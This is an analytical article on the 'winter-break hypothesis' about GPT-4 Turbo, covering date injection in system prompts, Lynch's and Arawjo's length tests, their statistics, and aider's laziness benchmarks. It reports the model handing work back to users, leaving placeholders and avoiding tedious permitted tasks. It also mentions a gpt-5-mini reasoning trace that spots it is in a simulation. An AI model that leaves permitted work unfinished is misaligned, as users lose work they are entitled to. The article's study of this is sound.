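# The winter-break hypothesis: did GPT-4 Turbo write shorter answers when told it was December?

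## What was the winter-break hypothesis, and how does a chatbot know the date?

The winter-break hypothesis is the claim that GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that OpenAI released in preview in November 2023, did less work when the date in its prompt fell in December, because it had learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays. Nobody has confirmed it. One developer's test found answers about 5% shorter with a December date than with a May date, but a second researcher could not reproduce the difference. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine later models with dates from throughout 2024 and found that scores varied with the date, but no date was consistently better or worse.

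### What the model receives

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a passage cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts a huge body of human writing well. Further training makes the model more likely to answer questions and follow instructions. A completion is one answer to one prompt. The program usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a long completion on one try and a short one on the next. A single disappointing answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

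If a chatbot gives today's date correctly, a person or a piece of software has supplied it, because the model's weights stay fixed after training and nothing in them works as a clock. In ChatGPT, the date is in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message. The provider or a developer writes this prompt to tell the model how to behave, and users normally never see it.

In ChatGPT, OpenAI's software supplied the date in the system prompt. In the autumn of 2023, a user asked GPT-4 for its system prompt and posted the result on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread called *GPT4 cut off date is now 2023.04?* The text named the model, gave April 2023 as its knowledge cutoff (the point where its training data ended), and included the line "Current date: 2023-10-21". Copies of the prompt from 6 December 2023 and 10 January 2024 have the same lines with the later dates filled in. Models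 sometimes invent a system prompt when asked for one, and someone in the forum thread suspected that this had happened here, but an invented date would be unlikely to match the real date in each copy.

This automatic insertion of the current date is called date injection. Providers do it so that a model can handle questions about "next Tuesday" or "last year". As a side effect, the date becomes part of the text the model uses to predict each token, even when the user only wants a Python function.

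Developers who build their own products reach the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In 2023, API users had to include the date in the prompt themselves. Rob Lynch, the developer behind the 5% figure, wrote two system prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, one with a May date and one with a December date.

### Date injection since GPT-5

API users lost that control with GPT-5. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that he had sent the model only the words "current date" through the API and it had replied with the correct date. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", it gave the same date in French, so it had received both his prompt and the hidden one. Willison knew of no published description of the hidden prompt and asked OpenAI for one.

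Other developers were angrier. *TO OPENAI*, a forum post from the same month, complained that the injected date was wrong for customers in some time zones, broke scheduling applications, and took priority over developers' own instructions. A later message in the thread pointed to higher computing costs for OpenAI itself. Providers save computation by storing their work on prompt openings that recur across requests. A date near the top makes every stored opening useless at midnight UTC, when the date changes.

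Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses, sets its simulations in the future so that it can rerun them unchanged on later models. The company complained that the injected date reveals to the model that it is in a simulation. *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a post by the company, includes reasoning from gpt-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. The reasoning mentions the conflict between the simulation's date (10 August 2026) and the injected one (17 September 2025), and contains a proposal to ask the user whether to simulate a start from the August date. Someone replying for OpenAI promised to consider letting developers override the date, but later wrote that this would not happen soon.

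The clash matters for anyone repeating Lynch's test today. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a February 2026 test in which four models were told to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini models gave that date, but Gpt-5-mini answered 12 February, the injected date, and cited the system message as its reason. On such a model, a "May" prompt and a "December" prompt would both carry the true date above them. A researcher who found no difference between the two could not tell whether the month had no effect or the model had ignored it. Users also reported the hidden date in a newer model, GPT-5.4, in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*.

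By 2026, at least one other provider was also inserting the date, though Andon Labs had believed that only OpenAI did this. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called Qwen3, a Chinese open model, through the reseller OpenRouter, it answered with the day's date. They had left the system prompt empty and given the model no internet access, and Qwen3's own template contains no date, so the provider must have inserted one.

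Many open models don't need a provider to supply the date, because it is added by their chat template, the code that arranges messages into the model's input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) studied six models, five of which have templates that read the computer's clock at the time of the request. The sixth, Llama 3.1, has a template that inserts 26 July 2024 unless someone passes it another date. With that default, the date in the prompt is the same all year, so it couldn't explain worse answers in December.

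### November and December 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference, as a cheaper successor to GPT-4 with training data up to April 2023. It did not say outright that ChatGPT was also moving to the new model, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. Users complained about ChatGPT, but Lynch tested GPT-4 Turbo through the API, so the complaints and the test may have involved different models.

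The complaints reached the press in the last days of November, when the news site Semafor reported that entrepreneurs, technology executives and other professionals were getting refusals, or instructions for doing the job themselves. One of them, the startup founder Matthew Wensing, had asked for roughly 50 lines of code. The chatbot wrote a few examples and suggested he use them as a template for the rest. When he asked GPT-4 for a list of upcoming calendar dates, it first suggested he try another tool. He wrote that GPT had "definitely gotten more resistant to doing tedious work".

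Users called this laziness, and the word came to describe answers that leave a task unfinished, use placeholders instead of doing the work, or hand the job back to the user. It did not mean that the model had lost the ability to do the work. Semafor noted that users could sometimes get what they wanted by rephrasing the request.

OpenAI (2023) responded from ChatGPT's account on the social network X at 4:24 in the morning UTC on 8 December, which was still the evening of the 7th in California. The company had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", it wrote. It had not updated the model since 11 November, the change was not intentional, model behaviour "can be unpredictable", and it was looking into a fix. (Sunny Nagpaul (2024), who covered Sam Altman's announcement the following February that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy, credited these words to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.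 They came from the product's account.)

One person replied to the statement by asking how the model's behaviour could change if OpenAI had changed nothing. Part of the answer is that a fixed model behaves differently when its input differs, and the date line in ChatGPT's system prompt changed automatically every day. OpenAI also gave its assurance only about the model and didn't mention the system prompt, which a company can rewrite without changing the model's weights.

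Another reply in the same thread already contains most of the hypothesis. Its author wondered whether language models "get seasonal depression", reasoning that a model that receives the date and imitates people might be less useful in winter, because about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere. The reply also suggested that people may just be bad at judging the performance of a complex system.

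Mike Swoopskee, a ChatGPT user, proposed the version that gave the idea its name. As Science Times (2023) paraphrased him, the model might have learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. Lynch posted his comparison of May and December on 11 December. The next day, Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven", but no stranger than the chatbot's other known quirks, such as giving better answers to users who claimed to have no hands.

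### Three claims in one

By then the phrase covered three claims: that the model was lazy, that the date made it lazy, and that it had learned this from human habits. They are easy to treat as one. Semafor, for example, went in one sentence from ChatGPT seeming lazier in December to users wondering whether it had learned this from people, and took the date's role for granted. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them could be false even if the ones before it were true.

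Screenshots of the laziness, like Wensing's, show that the model sometimes handed work back, but not that it did so more often than before. OpenAI's statement doesn't show an increase either, since it acknowledged feedback but gave no measurement. Someone in the thread asked whether users' expectations had risen, or whether people had begun to try a wider range of tasks. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would have to give the same tasks under the same settings to GPT-4 Turbo and an earlier model, or to the same service in October and in December, and count the unfinished answers. Counting characters is a poor substitute because it can miss placeholders in a long answer and make a complete short answer look unfinished.

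Testing whether the date was responsible requires an experiment that changes only the date and compares many completions, because completions vary even when the prompt stays the same. Watching ChatGPT through the season can't settle the question, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only in March 2023, leaving no earlier December to compare with, and this December came within weeks of a new model. The effect would also have to be big enough to explain the complaints, and an answer 5% shorter is a much milder problem than a refusal to write 50 lines of code.

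The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly, because Wensing ran into trouble in late November, when ChatGPT's system prompt still had a November date in it. The hypothesis could reasonably be extended to a holiday season that starts at Thanksgiving, but then a test of December against May leaves out the dates on which the complaints began. If developers who used GPT-4 Turbo through the API with no date in their prompts got the same unfinished work, then something other than the date was causing it.

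The claim about human habits needs the most evidence, because even a real date effect could easily have nothing to do with holidays. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues concluded that in the models they tested, the date acts as noise that differs for each model and each set of questions. A model could write less under December dates for similarly arbitrary reasons. A pattern across the calendar that resembles the human one would suggest human habits, and the two original versions of the idea predict different patterns. If the cause were something like seasonal depression, output should stay low through January and February, and it might recover if the prompt placed the user in Australia. If it were Swoopskee's postponed projects, output should pick up right after New Year in both hemispheres. Comparing one month with one other month cannot distinguish between these explanations.

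Any habit of writing shorter answers in December must have been in GPT-4 Turbo when OpenAI released it, because conversations do not alter the model's weights and OpenAI had not updated it since 11 November. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* instead described the theory as ChatGPT having learned from its interactions with people that late November and December are times to relax. A habit already in the model would appear whenever the prompt gave a December date, whatever the actual month, so Lynch could run both halves of his comparison in the same month.

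## What did Rob Lynch's test measure, and what can it show?

Rob Lynch measured the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to a single programming task. The system prompt gave the month as May for half the answers and December for the other half. CIO Dive described Lynch as head of product at UniCourt, a legal data company, while other outlets called him a data scientist, an AI researcher or an "LLM enthusiast". He posted his result on X on 11 December 2023, and Willison copied the text onto his own blog.

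The task was to write a machine-learning program "without libraries", the collections of ready-made code that programmers normally use for the routine parts of machine learning. Without them, a model must write out many tedious steps, which is the kind of work that users said ChatGPT was avoiding. Lynch sent the same request 477 times with each system prompt. The mean length of the responses was 4,298 with the May prompt and 4,086 with the December prompt. He compared the two sets of lengths with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, and reported p < 2.28e-07, or 0.000000228.

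The text of the post doesn't give the wording of the system prompts, so they may have contained just the name of a month or a full date, and the two dates may or may not have been in the same year. It doesn't name the machine-learning task, include the code or give the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. It also doesn't specify whether Lynch alternated between the months or collected all the answers for one before starting on the other. The reports in Semafor, TechSpot and CIO Dive don't give these details either. The post also gives no unit for the two means.

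### Characters or tokens?

Reports disagreed about the unit Lynch had measured. Saleem's article for the technology site Wccftech, *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*, gave the means as 4,298 and 4,086 tokens, but TechSpot wrote that Lynch had counted characters.

Tokens are impossible. OpenAI offered GPT-4 Turbo to developers under the name gpt-4-1106-preview, and that model could write at most 4,096 tokens in one answer. A developer who tried to set the maximum to 6,000 got an error message with the true limit and posted it on OpenAI's forum, in *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*. Microsoft's *gpt-4*, a catalogue page for OpenAI models that Microsoft offers to its own customers, gives the same limit for the same version. If no single answer can be longer than 4,096 tokens, the average can't be 4,298. (The model's advertised 128,000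 tokens, which Saleem also mentioned, are mostly room for input.)

The cost of the test also suggests that Lynch measured length in characters rather than tokens. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary of the episode, gives the unit as characters and the cost as about $28 per run. Lynch's two samples add up to about 4 million units. At the $30 per million output tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview*, 4 million tokens would have cost about $120. Four million characters, at the usual rate of roughly four to a token, make about a million tokens and would have cost about $30. That is close to the reported $28 if "run" means the whole experiment, as it surely does, since 954 answers at $28 each would have cost more than $26,000.

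The lengths are in characters, and the average answer was about 1,000 tokens long. The model's output limit was too high to cut answers short, though Lynch could have set a lower one.

### How big was the difference?

Answers to the same prompt vary in length, so two batches of 477 would have slightly different averages even if the month had no effect. In a t-test, the researcher divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that random variation alone tends to produce:

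t = difference / (s × √(2/n))

Here s is the standard deviation of single answers (how widely they spread around their average) and n is the number of answers in each batch. The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the month made no difference. Lynch's p-value is about 1 in 4.4 million. This is not the probability that the winter-break hypothesis is false, because a difference that isn't due to chance can have many causes.

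Lynch's post doesn't give the standard deviation. The calculation below derives it from his other figures, assuming he ran an ordinary two-sided test.

- The difference is 4,298 − 4,086 = 212 characters, or 4.9% of the May average.
- With 477 answers in each batch, p = 2.28e-07 corresponds to a t of about 5.2, so the standard error is 212 / 5.2, or about 41 characters.
- The formula then gives a standard deviation of about 630 characters.
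- The effect size d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 212 / 630, or about 0.34. By the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.
- The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 130 to 290 characters, or 3% to 7% of the May average.

A difference of 212 characters is about five lines of code in a program of roughly a hundred lines. If the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a random December answer would be shorter than a random May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. People probably couldn't notice that in ordinary use. SlashGear reported that Ian Arawjo, the researcher who could not reproduce the result, made the same point.

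Chance is a poor explanation for the difference Lynch found, although Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and chief technology officer of the software company Databricks, told CIO Dive that it was small and so "could well just be due to chance". It was small, but with 477 answers on each side, even a difference of 80 characters, less than 2%, would have passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Lynch's difference was more than twice that. Selective reporting is not a good explanation either. If Lynch had tried a dozen tasks and posted the most striking one, or stopped at the unusual number of 477 because he liked what he saw, he could easily have got p = 0.04 with no real effect, but not his actual p-value of 1 in 4.4 million.

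A fault in how he collected the answers is harder to rule out. If he ran all the May requests first and all the December requests afterwards, any change in OpenAI's service between the two batches would look like an effect of the month. Leaving that aside, his figures are good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo wrote slightly shorter answers to this request with this December prompt than with this May prompt, but the winter-break hypothesis is a much broader claim.

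### One task and two prompts

Repeating one task 477 times for each month gives a precise average for that task but almost no information about any other. The December prompt might shorten programs written without libraries, lengthen emails and leave summaries unchanged. The confidence interval of 130 to 290 characters doesn't account for such differences between tasks, because it covers only the variation between answers to the same request. A claim about GPT-4 Turbo's work in general needs a sample of many tasks, and Lynch tested one. He could have used the same 954 requests to test 53 different tasks, with nine answers per task for each month. The estimate for each task would have been less precise, but the results would have shown far more about the model in general.

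A deeper problem with comparing two prompts is that any change to a prompt shifts the model's token probabilities a little, which can change the average length of its answers. There is no reason to expect two different prompts to have exactly the same average, and with enough answers a t-test will find a "statistically significant" difference between almost any pair. Lynch needed to know whether 212 characters is a large difference compared with those produced by other changes of date, or by changes of wording in general.

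Lynch's post reports no control comparison to show how much trivial prompt changes affect answer length. He could have compared prompts dated 3 May and 17 May, or added an irrelevant sentence to one of the prompts, and seen how far the average length moved. If such changes often moved it by 200 characters, the December result would need no seasonal explanation, whereas shifts of 20 characters would make the result much more interesting.

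Even if dates affected length only arbitrarily, December answers would have had an even chance of being shorter than May answers. The winter-break hypothesis predicted the right direction, but that is weak evidence for it, about as strong as correctly predicting one coin toss.

Even if changing the month caused the difference in length, the model may not have been responding to the season. If both prompts gave the year as 2023, the May date fell one month after the end of the model's training data and the December date eight months after it, and a model might answer differently when the date is far beyond its training data. The model might also have responded to "May" differently because the word is a common verb as well as a month. And without answers to a prompt with no date, nobody can tell whether December made the answers shorter or May made them longer.

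Testing dates from the whole year, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later did with newer models, would have helped with some of this. Collecting 477 answers for each month would have cost roughly $170. If the answers for March or September had been as short as December's, it would be hard to attribute the short answers to a winter break.

### Is a shorter answer a lazier one?

Lynch measured length, but the complaints were about unfinished work, and shorter code can be just as complete. A program that uses the variable name "lr" twenty times where another uses "learning_rate" is 220 characters shorter, slightly more than the difference between May and December, and it does the same work. Models also tend to surround code with explanation. Ximalaya Technology Team described the measurement as the length of the generated code, but Lynch's post refers to completions, which would normally include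 any text before and after the code. If the measurement included that text, the December answers could have lost a sentence or two of closing advice without losing any of the program.

A few outright refusals among long, complete answers could in principle have lowered Lynch's December average. TechSpot described one such refusal, in which a user asked ChatGPT to fill in a file with many products and got a single entry, with the suggestion that he use it as a template for the rest. If one answer in twenty had been a refusal of about 100 characters, the average would have fallen by about 210 characters, almost exactly the difference Lynch found.

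The rest of Lynch's figures rule out a small number of flat refusals as the explanation. Enough of these very short answers to explain the result would have pushed the standard deviation of the December lengths above 900 characters. Even if every May answer had been the same length, the combined standard deviation for the two batches would have been about 650, but Lynch's p-value implies 630.

Other kinds of laziness could explain the drop in average length. If a tenth of the December answers had stopped halfway through the program, the average would have fallen by about as much as it did, and the spread would still be consistent with the results. The figures fit equally well if every December answer was complete and slightly more concise. The difference would matter a lot to a user, but the averages are the same in both cases.

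Lynch's task allowed a much better measure, because programs can be tested. He could have run the programs from both batches and counted how many trained a model and made sensible predictions. He could also have searched the answers for placeholders, such as a comment with instructions to add the missing code. Either count would have been closer to what people meant by laziness, and neither would have required more API requests.

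### How the result spread

Lynch gave no cause for his result in the text of his post, but he tagged several accounts, including those of OpenAI and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who specialises in AI. In November, CIO Dive reported, Mollick had written that his "anecdotal testing" suggested GPT-4 might have become lazy. Saleem presented Mollick as explaining Lynch's result, writing that Mollick believed GPT-4 Turbo had learned from people's tendency to do less work in December. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’ as GPT-4 Turbo apparently learns from* followed Wccftech's report and also credited the idea to Mollick, though Mike Swoopskee had proposed it before Lynch ran his test.

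Some coverage claimed more than Lynch's test had shown. Saleem's article described a 4.9% difference in length as a 5% fall in "productivity", and its headline used the word "proves". TechRadar repeated that the model was about 5% less productive, but added that one experiment was not enough for a firm conclusion. Semafor reported that the model's answers were 5% shorter in December, as if this held for answers in general. *ChatGPT catches holiday fever*, an item in The Rundown AI's newsletter, called the December answers "much shorter" and said that statistically significant data supported the theory that ChatGPT had learned to relax over the holidays. Lynch had found a significant difference in length, but he had no data on learning.

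SlashGear pointed out that Lynch had tested GPT-4 Turbo and not ChatGPT, which several other reports missed. It also found his explanations "fairly convincing" and noted that at least 2,300 people had liked the post. Two days after Lynch's post, van der Watt (2023) wrote in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that the test was invalid, based on Arawjo's objection that the lengths were not normally distributed. Nagpaul was still reporting Lynch's finding in *Fortune* the following February.

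The outlets disagreed most about whether anyone had confirmed the result. TechRadar cited one report of a successful reproduction and called for more. TechSpot described the finding as "by no means conclusive" but wrote that others had independently reproduced it. CIO Dive reported that some users had difficulty reproducing it.

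## Did anyone reproduce the result?

The best-documented attempt to reproduce Lynch's result found no statistically significant difference between May and December, but it was too small to show that Lynch was wrong. Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, ran that test within two days of Lynch's post. Press reports mentioned other successes and failures, mostly without enough detail to judge them. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model, so the test can't ordinarily be repeated on it.

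### Arawjo's attempt

Arawjo led the development of ChainForge, a free program for sending many versions of a prompt to a language model and comparing the answers. Van der Watt wrote that Arawjo had used the correct type of test for this kind of data and found no difference in length, but gave no figures. The figures come second-hand from Ximalaya Technology Team, which wrote that an unnamed user, very probably Arawjo, had collected 80 samples for each month with ChainForge, and that a t-test had given p ≈ 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

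These accounts seem slightly inconsistent, because Arawjo objected to Lynch's use of a t-test, yet the p-value of 0.089 supposedly comes from one. Arawjo may have run a t-test first and a different test later, or Ximalaya Technology Team may have misnamed the test. Neither account gives the task, the system prompts or the temperature, so Arawjo may not have repeated Lynch's exact request. They also omit which month had the longer answers, which greatly affects what his result means.

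### Was the t-test the wrong test?

Arawjo objected that the answers' lengths, in characters or tokens, are not normally distributed (they don't follow a bell curve). He was probably right about the lengths, because a model that occasionally stops early or adds a long explanation will produce a lopsided spread. Many textbooks teach that a t-test requires normal data, and the shape of the data does matter when there are only a few observations.

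Whether answer lengths follow a bell curve matters much less with 477 answers per month. A t-test compares averages, and by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values closely follows a bell curve even when the single values do not. In *The Importance of the Normality Assumption in Large Public Health Data Sets*, Lumley, Diehr and colleagues (2002) described the belief that t-tests are valid only for normal data as widespread but incorrect. They used the yearly medical costs of 6,918 people in Washington State, which ranged from nothing to $22,452 with an average of $389, very far from a bell curve. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and plotted the averages. Even with 65 people per sample, the averages were close to normal.

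Lynch's answer lengths varied far less than the medical costs. Their standard deviation, calculated from his p-value, was about 15% of the average, compared with more than 200% for the costs. The model's output limit also kept any answer from being much more than four times the average length.

Arawjo may well have used a rank test such as Mann-Whitney, the usual alternative to a t-test, though van der Watt doesn't name the test Arawjo used. In a rank test, the researcher sorts all the answers by length and checks whether those from one month tend to come earlier in the order. This tests whether a random December answer is more likely than not to be shorter than a random May answer, which can be true even when the two months have the same average length.

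Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, used simulations to show how much the t-test and the rank test can disagree. In one case, he drew 1,000 values from each of two skewed distributions with the same mean and median but standard deviations that differed by 10%. Over 10,000 repetitions, the t-test gave a significant result about 5% of the time, as it should when the means are equal. The rank test gave one 99% of the time because it was sensitive to the difference in spread. Fagerland concluded that researchers who want to compare means in large studies should use the t-test, even for heavily skewed data. He also advised against choosing the test based on a preliminary check for normality, since in a large sample such a check detects even slight departures from a bell curve.

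So the objection doesn't invalidate Lynch's result, but a rank test would have taken him only a minute and could have helped show what kind of shortening he had found. If every December answer was slightly shorter, a rank test on his 954 answers should give a p-value well under one in a million. If a tenth of the December answers stopped halfway and the rest were unchanged, the averages would differ by about as much, but the p-value would be about 0.01.

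The t-test also assumes that the answers are independent, which is a greater concern. *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a fixed version of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the same multiple-choice physics task every three hours for about three months, averaging the scores of ten responses each time. The prompt and settings never changed, but the scores rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. If answer length in GPT-4 Turbo followed similar cycles, collecting the two months' answers at different times of day could create a difference or hide one. Alternating between the two months' prompts during collection protects against this, but using a rank test instead of a t-test does not.

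### Was the attempt large enough?

A more basic weakness of Arawjo's attempt is that 80 answers per month are too few to detect an effect of the size Lynch reported. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and it can be calculated from the number of answers and the effect size d.

With 80 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/80), or about 0.16 standard deviations. To reach p < 0.05, the observed difference has to be about twice that, or 0.31 standard deviations. Lynch's effect was 0.34, barely above this threshold. Even if the true effect were exactly what Lynch had measured, a test of this size would have a power of about 56%, meaning it would miss significance nearly half the time.

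Researchers often aim for 80%. The number of answers needed per group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of passing it. For Lynch's effect, n is about 140.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the 95% confidence interval for Lynch's estimate extends down to about 130 characters, or d = 0.21. People also tend to share striking results more than dull ones, and striking results are more often overestimates. The table gives the power of a two-sided t-test for both effect sizes.

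| Answers per month | Power if d = 0.34 | Power if d = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 26% |
| 140 | 80% | 42% |
| 200 | 92% | 55% |
| 360 | over 99% | 80% |
| 477 | over 99% | 90% |

A rank test would have made little difference. For data that follow a bell curve, it needs about 5% more answers than a t-test to reach the same power.

Ximalaya Technology Team suggested that the sample size and the choice between characters and tokens might explain the different outcomes. The sample size easily could, but the unit probably could not unless the mix of code and prose also changed between the months, because character and token counts rise and fall together. The team also wrote that the cost of the original test, about $28, limited larger samples. At that rate, 140 answers per month would have cost about $8 and 360 about $21, so a much more decisive replication was affordable.

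### What does p = 0.089 mean?

According to van der Watt, Arawjo said there was no evidence of a seasonal disorder in ChatGPT. That is a weaker claim than saying the month has no effect. A non-significant result means only that a difference this large would not be very unusual if the month didn't matter, and the same might be true if it did.

Taken alone, the p-value of 0.089 that people cited against Lynch is slight evidence for his effect. In a test with 80 answers per month, a p-value close to 0.089 is about twice as likely if the effect is real as it is if there is no effect.

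A confidence interval would have made this clear, because it shows more than whether a result passed a significance test. The reports don't include one, but it can be reconstructed from the p-value and the sample size, which imply a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. If Arawjo's answers varied as much as Lynch's, the difference is about 170 characters, give or take about 200.

If his December answers were the shorter ones, the interval runs from about 370 characters shorter than May's to about 30 characters longer. It includes zero, but Lynch's difference of 212 characters is near the middle. The two tests would then agree well, so calling his a failed replication would be misleading. Pooling them would give slightly stronger evidence of a difference than Lynch's data alone.

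If his December answers were the longer ones, the interval runs from about 370 characters longer to about 30 shorter and does not overlap Lynch's. Two tests of the same effect would disagree this much by chance less than once in 2,000 tries, so something else would have to differ between them, such as the task, the wording of the prompts or the time of day. That would count against the winter-break hypothesis, because a habit learned from human holidays should not reverse when a different person runs the test.

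The published accounts aren't enough to tell which of these cases applies. To show that the month makes no meaningful difference, Arawjo would have needed a narrow interval close to zero. Ruling out a difference of 2% in either direction would have taken over 400 answers for each month, about as many as Lynch collected.

### Other reported attempts

TechSpot said that others had "independently reproduced" the result, but readers cannot check this because the article names nobody and gives no sample size, task or p-value. TechRadar had also mentioned a single success, which may have been the same one. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result, but it was equally vague about them.

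Mixed reports on social media are consistent with both a real effect and no effect, so counting reported successes against reported failures wouldn't help much. If Lynch's effect were real and five people each tested it with 80 answers per month, the chance that all five would get a significant result would be only about 5%, so one should expect a mixture of successes and failures. If there were no effect and 20 people tested for it, the chance that at least one would find significantly shorter answers in December would be about 40%, and that person would have the most interesting post.

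Repeating Lynch's exact request with his exact prompts could confirm that the difference he found was not a fluke or a fault in how he collected the answers. Only a test on other tasks could show that the result applies more widely, and neither TechSpot nor CIO Dive describes such a test.

### Can anyone still run the test?

Developers can no longer call the model Lynch tested, gpt-4-1106-preview, through OpenAI's standard API. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of models it is retiring, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date. The list also included the model in a batch due for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026), which relayed OpenAI's email about that batch, a user pointed out the double entry and wrote that the model was already gone from the API. The same user's later list gives the October date only for fine-tuned versions, which developers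 have trained further on their own examples. Those versions would have been poor substitutes for the original because the extra training could change the length of their answers.

Both dates have now passed. By November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed the model among its upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI shut down the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on the same day in March, and was due to shut down the April 2024 version in October. Microsoft's cloud service doesn't get around the shutdowns, because Microsoft planned to start moving customers from its copy of the November 2023 version to GPT-4o no earlier than March 2025.

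Researchers might still be able to test GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI tells developers that it can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date if they contact its sales team. OpenAI could also run the comparison itself, at trivial cost, if it has kept the weights. Without OpenAI's help, researchers can test only other models, as the 2026 date studies did, and a date effect in another model would not show that GPT-4 Turbo had one.

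Lynch may still have his 954 completions, and Arawjo may still have his 160. If so, either could publish the direction of the difference, the results of both kinds of test and a count of unfinished programs.

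## What else could explain GPT-4 Turbo's laziness?

GPT-4 Turbo probably tended to leave code unfinished from its release, whatever the date in the prompt. The evidence on timing fits this explanation better than the winter-break hypothesis, but nobody seems to have compared the model with its predecessor on enough tasks to be sure. Changes to OpenAI's service and in what users noticed may have added to the complaints.

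If the new model was lazy from its release, complaints should have begun in November, when people started using it, and continued after the holidays. Developers who put no date in their prompts should have seen the same unfinished work. Under the winter-break hypothesis, complaints should have started in December and ended in early January.

### Was the model lazy from its release?

The complaints reached the press before December began, and The Decoder's *OpenAI ships less lazy GPT-4 model and lowers prices for GPT-3.5* dates them to November and December. OpenAI could have made the new model lazy without intending to. According to a statement Nagpaul attributed to Altman, separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behaviour.

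The best measurements come from aider, an open-source programming assistant that sends a user's code to a language model and applies the edits it returns. Its developer, Paul Gauthier, had a test of 133 small Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three. In December 2023 he published a harder test in *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*.

Gauthier searched nine popular open-source projects for long methods (functions that belong to a class, a larger block of code) and turned 89 of them into tasks. In each task, the model had to move the method out of its class and leave the rest of the program working. A person could do most of this by cutting and pasting, but a model has to write the whole method out again. GPT-4 Turbo often wrote a comment like "…include original method body…" instead. An automatic test checked whether the new file was valid Python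 and whether the moved function contained about as much code as the original. This test is much closer to what users meant by laziness than Lynch's character count.

With aider's usual format for edits, GPT-4 Turbo completed 20% of the tasks and left lazy comments in 12 of the 89. Gauthier then had it write its edits as unified diffs, a standard way of listing the lines to remove and add. The score rose to 61%, and lazy comments appeared in only 4 tasks. The score measures more than laziness, because the model failed about 71 tasks in the usual format and at most 12 of those failures involved a lazy comment.

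The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 26% in the usual format and 59% with unified diffs, although 28% of the tasks were too long for it to read. It completed about 36% of the remaining tasks in the usual format and 82% with unified diffs. This suggests that the older model was more thorough, but the remaining tasks were also shorter and probably easier, and Gauthier didn't report how many lazy comments the model wrote.

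The example request in Gauthier's article contains no date. He didn't print the full system prompt, so it may have included one. Even so, changing the format cut the number of tasks with lazy comments by two thirds while the season stayed the same. Gauthier also tried telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. These appeals, which users had widely recommended, lowered the scores.

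### The January update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-0125-preview, on 25 January 2024. Its announcement, *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), said the new version completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task", but did not say what caused the laziness. *OpenAI Embeddings* (2024), an article on the news site Voicebot, noted that OpenAI was vague about the other improvements too.

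The release shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but not that the problem lasted into January, since the company could have started work on a fix in December. It also makes later complaints harder to interpret, because if they had died down in February, either the fix or the end of the holidays could have been the cause. Only data from the first three and a half weeks of January, before the release, could have distinguished the two explanations, and no published count of unfinished answers seems to cover that period.

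Altman's remark on 4 February is slight evidence that the laziness continued into January. According to VCPost's *Lazy ChatGPT?* (2024), he wrote on X that GPT-4 had made "a slow start on its new year's resolutions" but "should be much less lazy now". He was joking, though, and offered no measurements. OpenAI had acknowledged complaints but denied updating the model since 11 November, so Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* was wrong to report that OpenAI had revealed in December that an update had made the model worse.

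Gauthier ran his test on the January model soon after its release. He reported in aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* that it did worse than the November model with unified diffs. It did better than the November model in aider's older format, but its score there was still lower than both models' scores with unified diffs. OpenAI may therefore have been right that the new version was more thorough in some uses. The scores below, all with unified diffs, come from Gauthier's December article and aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*, which he last updated in April 2025.

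| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
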